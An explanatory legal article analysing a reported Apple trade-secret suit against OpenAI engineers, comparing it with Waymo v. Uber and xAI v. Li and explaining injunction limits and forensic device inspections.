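Some employers have tried to get the same result without a contract by arguing that a person who knows enough secrets will inevitably use them in a similar job. An appeals court in Chicago accepted this argument in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) and upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker, which made Gatorade, for about five months.

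A California appeals court rejected the theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a vice president of sales at Schlage, had gone to Kwikset, a rival lock maker that also sold to Home Depot. He knew Schlage's prices and plans, and the court accepted that some of this could be a trade secret. It still refused to keep him out of the job, because doing so would give Schlage the benefit of a non-compete agreement he had never signed.

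Biermann (2026), in *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI*, points out that trade-secret suits are the main protection left to California employers, who can't stop their staff from leaving. This makes it more plausible that Apple is trying to hold back its employees, as OpenAI complains, but it also gives courts a reason to take such suits seriously. If companies could neither keep their engineers nor protect their files, they would have less reason to share information with those engineers.

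Most of the 400 or so people at OpenAI can work on any product, including one that competes with Apple's. A judge could only forbid them from using or disclosing Apple's secrets.

Liu is in a different position because Apple alleges specific downloads and says he ran its circuit designs in a simulator. A judge who found that evidence convincing could keep him off similar circuits for a while. Tan is a harder case because he runs all of OpenAI's hardware work, so an order keeping him off hardware would more or less take away his job. A judge could more safely bar him from interviewing Apple employees or dealing with the metal-finishing partner.

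Apple also wanted to bar OpenAI from soliciting Apple's proprietary information, according to Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could have kept recruiting Apple employees as fast as before, but its interviewers would have had to stop asking for anything that revealed Apple's unreleased work.

### What an engineer could still do

In the Waymo case, Alsup dismissed Waymo's claim to a broad secret about how to position the lasers in a sensor as "Optics 101". He wrote that general engineering principles are part of the "intellectual equipment of technical employees", so nobody can own them. But he thought one exact figure in Waymo's design probably was a secret, because Waymo said it had taken months of trial and error to find it.

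Consider an engineer who designed power circuits at Apple for ten years, took no files, and now works on OpenAI's speaker. A ban on using Apple's secrets would affect her roughly as follows:

| What she does | Would the ban allow it? |
|---|---|
| Designs a circuit from textbooks and chip makers' data sheets | Yes |
| Buys an iPhone and takes its battery apart | Yes, because reverse engineering is lawful |
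| Asks a supplier she met through Apple for the price of a standard part | Yes |
| Rejects a glue because she remembers it failing Apple's heat test | Doubtful |
| Chooses the same spacing between two parts that she used at Apple | Doubtful, especially if she tried no others |
| Reuses a colleague's simulation that began, unknown to her, as an Apple file | Doubtful for her, but OpenAI could be in trouble if the colleague knew |
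| Opens an old Apple test report to check a number | No |

The doubtful cases are the ones that would delay OpenAI. An engineer who learned at Apple that a glue failed can't forget it, and if she recommends another glue at OpenAI, she may not be able to say why. OpenAI could have someone who never worked at Apple repeat the tests and choose the glue. This might take a few weeks, roughly the head start Apple says OpenAI shouldn't have.

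She would also be wise to keep notes of the numbers she tries, because they would make her much safer if she reaches Apple's number honestly. One of Uber's engineers testified that the exact figure in Waymo's design had little importance and "was easy to type". Alsup didn't find this credible, and Uber had no better explanation for using the same figure.

### How examiners copy, search and clean a device

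A ban on use is hard to police without looking at devices. A typical forensic inspection goes like this:

1. The owner hands over the device, and the examiner records who has it at each stage. For an online account, the examiner needs the password and usually a security code as well.
2. The examiner makes a forensic image, using equipment that prevents any change to the original, and calculates a hash from it. A hash is a long number that works like a fingerprint, so both sides can later check that nobody has altered the copy.
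3. The examiner searches the image for the plaintiff's files. A matching hash finds an exact copy even if someone has renamed it, but changing one character in the file changes the hash, so the examiner also searches for keywords and project names. System records may show when someone opened a file, plugged in a USB drive or wiped the machine.
4. The owner's lawyers review the results and remove private or legally protected material before the other side sees anything.
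5. The examiner deletes the plaintiff's files from the device, checks that they are gone and returns it. The image stays in safe keeping as evidence.

The copying has to come first, because deleting Apple's files from an uncopied laptop could destroy evidence.

The parties can have a neutral examiner inspect the images and report only what they have agreed he should look for. The October stipulation instead lets Apple's expert inspect them. That probably saves time and argument, but it makes the fourth step more important, because the first outsider to open the files works for OpenAI's competitor.

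### What an inspection exposes

An OpenAI hardware engineer's laptop probably holds OpenAI's designs as well as any leftover Apple ones. Apple has separately sought to examine the unreleased device early, according to World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI's mystery hardware* (2026). That examination would reveal OpenAI's plans to a competitor. A judge could let only outside lawyers and experts see the plans, but the experts would still remember them afterward, and Apple has the same concern about what engineers remember.

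The shared systems that Apple originally asked to inspect would expose even more. A Slack channel with one Apple file in it could also contain months of discussion about OpenAI's costs, delays and suppliers.

Personal phones are a different problem because they hold medical messages, family photographs and perhaps applications for other jobs. An examiner looking for circuit diagrams doesn't need to read any of this, but copies all of it. An engineer may also have written to a lawyer about the lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege protects those messages, so someone has to find and remove them.

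Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, so an engineer may use the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to refuse to answer questions and sometimes to unlock a device. Companies don't have this right. In the Waymo case, Levandowski refused to answer most questions, and Judge Alsup wrote that this had frustrated Waymo's attempts to learn how he had used the files. Liu, however, has given the court a declaration.

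Davila's 2017 order suggests that he looks for the least intrusive step that will work. Brunswick wanted marshals to help deliver copies of two men's email accounts to the court. Davila decided that copies were unnecessary and told Google and the hosting company Rackspace to preserve the accounts. Brunswick also wanted an order under the DTSA to seize a company phone and laptop that one of the men had refused to return. Davila told the man to bring them to the next hearing and not to touch their contents until then. His remark that inspecting every device and repository with Apple secrets on it was a "huge ask" is consistent with that approach.

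### Waymo v. Uber

Levandowski worked on LiDAR, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. He downloaded the files in December 2015, wiped his work laptop a week later and resigned in January. Uber bought his new company, Otto, for about $680 million that August and put him in charge of its self-driving work. Alsup found that Uber knew, or should have known, that he had the files.

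Even so, Alsup refused to ban Uber from using the 121 trade secrets Waymo had listed. Some weren't secrets, and few had turned up in Uber's technology. A ban on all of them would in effect have stopped Uber's programme until trial. He wouldn't even ban the features for which Waymo had its best evidence, because the hardship to Uber would have been out of proportion to what Waymo had shown. He took these steps instead:

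- Uber had to stop its staff from using the downloaded files, and use all its authority as an employer to get them back to Waymo or the court by noon on 31 May 2017, 20 days later.
- Uber had to take Levandowski off LiDAR and do everything it could to keep him from discussing it with colleagues, suppliers or customers.
- By 23 June, Uber had to identify under oath everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files. It had to interview people, because Alsup didn't think keyword searches of its servers were enough.
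- Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect all of Uber's ongoing LiDAR work, including source code, notes and emails.
- A special master, an outsider who checks compliance for the judge, would monitor Uber and visit its offices.

Waymo had to post a $5 million bond.

Alsup put no special restriction on the work of two other men who had left Waymo for Otto, a manager and an engineer, though both had exported a few confidential documents shortly before leaving. The manager swore that he had exported them for his job at Waymo and hadn't kept copies, and he produced offer letters in which Otto and Uber had told him not to bring anyone's confidential information. Alsup's decision is a good guide to how a judge might treat most of the former Apple employees at OpenAI, so OpenAI would want to find similar letters in its files.

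In a follow-up order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, Alsup kept the 31 May deadline but made exceptions for issues that Levandowski had raised and for disputes over privilege. Uber fired Levandowski on 30 May, less than three weeks after an order that formally left him employed. Alsup had expected something like this, and had written that Uber was free to threaten to fire Levandowski if he didn't return the files.

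By January 2018, Waymo was accusing Uber of so much litigation misconduct that Alsup had to decide how much the jury could hear about it (*Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2018). The companies settled that February, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

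Patricia Dyck, a lawyer quoted by Biermann, thinks OpenAI would be best off starting its hardware over or changing course "like Uber did". But Alsup's order didn't force Uber out of the self-driving business. Uber kept its programme for more than three years after the order and sold it in December 2020, after a fatal crash and heavy losses.

### The order against xAI's former engineer

xAI accused Xuechen Li of taking confidential files when he was planning to join OpenAI. On 2 September 2025, Judge Lin granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. In *X.AI Corp v. Xuechen Li* (2025), she signed a modified version of xAI's own draft, which helps explain how demanding it was.

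Li had three business days to hand over his personal devices and accounts such as Gmail and iCloud for up to 14 days. He also had to provide his passwords and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He could buy a new phone and open new accounts if he transferred nothing from the old ones. Lin limited these requirements to devices and accounts Li had created or used since he started at xAI.

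She let Li withhold messages with his lawyers if he listed them and handed over the rest, for example by having an outside firm copy the devices and black out the protected parts. If he wanted to rely on his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, he had one day to say which parts of the order he refused to obey.

The restrictions on Li's work were harsher than those on Levandowski's. Until xAI confirmed that its files were gone, Li couldn't do any generative AI work for OpenAI or another competitor, or even discuss the subject with their staff. For an AI engineer, this came close to a ban on working at all. Judge Lin tied the ban to the deletion of files, not merely to what Li knew, but xAI could have kept him out of work for a long time by delaying its confirmation. The best safeguard was the expiry date of 7 October, which Lin could extend for good cause or if both sides agreed.

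In February 2026, Bloomberg Law still described Li as an engineer who had "intended to join OpenAI". xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed in June, but we don't know how its case against Li ended or whether xAI ever confirmed that the files were gone.

### Where Apple's requests fall

Apple originally asked for less control over people's work than either Waymo or xAI obtained, but for access to far more people's devices:

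| | Waymo v. Uber | xAI v. Li | Apple's original request | The October stipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and accounts | Uber had to trace every copy of the files | One man gave up his own for up to 14 days | All that held Apple's secrets, plus shared repositories | Images of devices and accounts holding Apple information; 14 employees' devices, according to press reports |
| Limits on work | One engineer off LiDAR | No generative AI work for competitors until xAI confirmed deletion | None reported | None reported |
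| Rival's product | Waymo could inspect all LiDAR work | No inspection | Files in OpenAI's repositories | Only what is on the imaged devices and accounts |
| Apple's or the other plaintiff's files | Return within 20 days | Return of paper, deletion of digital copies | Recovery | No return or deletion reported |

Alsup let Waymo's lawyers inspect Uber's laboratory only after Waymo had shown that Uber's sensor matched its own in two unusual details. Waymo said it had no evidence that Uber was using its files until December 2016, when a supplier accidentally emailed it a drawing of Uber's circuit board. As of October, Apple had not publicly shown a comparable match, so its case for searching OpenAI's repositories was weaker than its case for copying the devices of people it could name.

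The narrowed request is closer to the order against Li because it depends on evidence about particular people. It is also much easier on them, since an engineer usually gets a laptop back within a day or two of handing it over for copying. Copying a laptop and a phone from each of 14 engineers would produce 28 images. Doing the same for 400 engineers would produce 800, most of them from people Apple hasn't accused of anything.

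Apple may get through discovery some of what it gave up, because the late-October order that AppleInsider reported could help it trace its files without copying everyone's phone.

The most obvious gap in the stipulation is that it apparently leaves Apple's files on the original devices. The defendants have promised not to open them, but an engineer who keeps an old Apple folder next to her family photographs could easily do so by accident. Once the expert has the device images, the companies could sensibly agree to remove the files from the devices themselves.

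If the images show that Liu used Apple's circuits in his work at OpenAI, Apple could also ask Davila to keep him off that work, as Alsup did with Levandowski. Alsup told Waymo it could seek further orders "right up to the day of trial", and the reported terms of the stipulation don't prevent Apple from doing the same.
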